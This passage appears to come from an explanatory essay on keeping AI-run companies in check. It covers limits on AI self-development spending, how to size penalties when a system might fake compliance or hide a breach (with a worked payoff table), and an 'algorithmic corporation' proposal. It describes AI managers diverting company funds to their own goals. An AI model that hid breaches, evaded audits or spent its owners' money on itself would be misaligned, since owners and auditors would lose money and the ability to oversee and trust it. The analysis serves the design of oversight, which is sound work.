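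A limit should also come with a plan for the money or computing it frees. IFP proposes this for the whole AI industry. If automated research passed an agreed risk threshold, developers would have incentives to move staff and computing to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. IFP acknowledges that slowing AI progress could delay economic growth and new medicines. The warehouse company could put the freed money toward a larger payout.

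Harsh penalties for breaking the limit could backfire. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge AI behavior imperfectly, penalties must be strong enough to discourage self-serving behavior, but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control becomes more attractive. As an invented example, suppose a system loses 3 points by keeping to the limit and 4 points by hiding a breach, which always works. Auditors catch 90% of open breaches and wrongly punish 10% of systems that comply. If the penalty is above 10 points, a system loses more on average by complying than by hiding a breach.

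| Penalty | Average cost of keeping to the limit | Average cost of an open breach | Cost of a hidden breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 6 points | 3.6 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 20 points | 5 | 18 | 4 |

Keeping to the limit is the system's best option only if the penalty is between 3.75 and 10 points. Better auditing would help more than a larger penalty, because fewer honest systems would be penalized by mistake and breaches would be harder to hide.

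### Corporations that people own and AI systems run

Some of these controls could be part of the company's legal form. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. The main aim is to identify which AI caused a harm and who is responsible for it, so a public registry would record each A-corp's human owners.

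An owner would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could spend the company's money and issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. The registry could publish these limits so that a supplier's software would reject orders above them.

Checking purchases against the registry, outside the company, would make a spending limit harder to evade. But a system limited to $100 per purchase could still make a thousand purchases, so it would also need a yearly limit. The check also wouldn't show whether a server will be used to plan deliveries or to train a new model. In the proposal, the AI manager can spend the company's assets as it likes and decides what the other systems may spend. Owners who want to restrain the manager would have to set some of the registry's limits themselves and keep the power to change them.

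Arbel and colleagues make two arguments that AI-run companies will be careful with money, but neither protects the owners much. They expect AI managers to look after the company's money because they need it, especially for computing, to pursue their goals. But careful managers could save money for their own goals, and Arbel and colleagues also expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers. They also expect companies that squander their resources to go out of business, but the warehouse company could lose $3 million a year indefinitely, since it has $30 million left each year after maintenance.

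They also suggest that AI managers could pay the systems under them by letting those systems spend some of the company's assets on their own goals. The human owners might object. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner could take out all the assets as dividends and close the company. But owners are unlikely to close a business that produces $30 million a year to stop a $3 million loss. If the company is doing well, they might instead offer the AI managers a similar "salary".

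If a salary of $1 million a year ended the $3 million loss, the owners would be $2 million better off. But if the systems accepted the salary and kept overspending, the owners would lose $4 million a year. A share of the profits would be a weak incentive, because with a 5% share the systems would lose only $150,000 by wasting $3 million and would still get $15 million of computing for themselves.

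A salary that grew with the company would also give the systems the same reason to expand it that human managers have. Any salary should therefore be a fixed amount that the owners can withdraw, and whatever the systems spend on improving themselves should count toward the limit on self-development. Paying a salary would not benefit the owners if a system has no goals beyond its instructions.
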